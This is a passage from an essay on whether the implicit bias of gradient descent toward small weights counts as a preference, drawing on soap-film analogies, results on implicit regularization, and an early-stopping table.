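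A preference doesn't have to be perfectly consistent. Shoppers sometimes switch between two products when a shop adds a third that nobody buys, and we still say that they have preferences. If gradient descent always came within a tenth of a percent of the smallest weights, it would be more consistent than most shoppers. Vardi and Shamir prove only that it comes within a factor of two, and only for a single unit.

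For larger networks, whether an approximate ranking exists is mostly an empirical question. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, developed a way to investigate it. They assume that the trained weights minimize the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the slopes of the penalty must exactly cancel the slopes of the loss. They measure the slopes of the loss and look for the penalty whose slopes come closest to cancelling them.

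They tried this on networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits with dropout. Earlier theory had shown that in linear models, dropout acts much like a penalty on squared weights. In these networks, the best penalty of that kind accounted for only a small part of the slopes. Retraining the networks with that penalty in place of dropout didn't give the same accuracy on new digits. A more complicated penalty might have worked better, so these results don't prove that no ranking exists.

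### Soap films

Finding a ranking may not be much evidence of a preference either. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape with less area than any slightly different shape. Ranking shapes by area predicts the film's shape on many kinds of frame, but nobody thinks the film prefers a small area. Surface tension pulls on each patch of film until the forces balance, and nothing in the film measures the total area.

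Like training, a soap film can get stuck in a local minimum. A film stretched between two equal rings forms a narrow-waisted tube. If we pull the rings apart, two flat discs, one across each ring, would eventually have less total area than the tube. The film stays a tube for a while anyway, because any small change would increase its area.

Gradient descent on a linear model computes the loss and its slopes, but never the sum of the squared weights. The weights end up small because every step is a multiple of the inputs. Rudoler and colleagues make the same point about their method. If training with an explicit penalty gives the same weights as some other technique, the two are equivalent on the training data, but this doesn't mean the original training used the penalty.

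### What a defender of preference could add

The defender has to say what training has that the soap film lacks. A ranking that predicts which weights training returns on new data sets is not enough, since area also predicts the film's shape on new frames. The ranking does have to predict new cases, because a ranking that doesn't is too easy to find. Vardi and Shamir note that we could set R to 0 for whatever weights training returns on a given data set and to 1 for all others. This R "explains" every result in the same way that the lectern's desire to stay put explains why it stays.

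The defender might add that having a preference means giving something up for it. In a linear model that trains to the end, favoring small weights doesn't worsen the fit, because it only decides between perfect fits. Stopping early does give up some fit for smaller weights. In the two-weight model, we can calculate the penalty on squared weights that would lead to the same weights if training continued to the end.

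| Steps before stopping | Output for y = +1 | Strength of the equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Stopping early therefore gives up some accuracy on the training data for smaller weights, just as a penalty would. Rudoler and colleagues confirmed a more general version of this in linear regression with ten weights. But the rate at which accuracy is traded for smaller weights falls from 40 to 0.12 in nineteen steps, and a rate that changes this much only because time has passed doesn't reflect much of a settled preference.

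Even if a preference required a steady rate of exchange, a soap bubble would still qualify. Its surface would be smaller if the air inside were compressed further, and it settles at the size where the two effects balance. In a sense, the bubble has a larger surface in exchange for less compression.

The defender's best addition is that a preference has to guide the choice. Some part of the process must use a ranking, so that changing this part alone would change the outcome. An outcome that only looks as if it came from a ranking isn't enough. Barrett and Dherin's penalty illustrates both cases. In ordinary gradient descent, its strength is always a quarter of the step size, and the program has no separate setting for it. They also tried adding the penalty to the loss explicitly, with its own strength. The program then computes the penalty at every step and uses it to change the weights,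 and an engineer can make it stronger without changing the step size.

By this standard, weight decay is a better candidate for a preference than any implicit bias, because it has a fixed strength and a line of code implements it. An engineer wrote that line, but a preference can come from outside, as our liking for rich food does. Someone who thinks a thermostat has a minimal goal could reasonably say training with weight decay has a minimal preference.

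Written as an objective, the bias would still be a preference for small weights. To defend the claim that training prefers color, someone would need a ranking that puts color-based solutions above shape-based ones, whatever the units and image format. The trade-off between this ranking and the loss would also have to stay fixed throughout training. A researcher could fit such a ranking on some data sets, then use it unchanged on others to predict how much loss relying on color could add before networks stopped relying on it. None of the theorems here provides such a ranking, because they all rank weights or matrices, and which features those rankings favor depends on the data.
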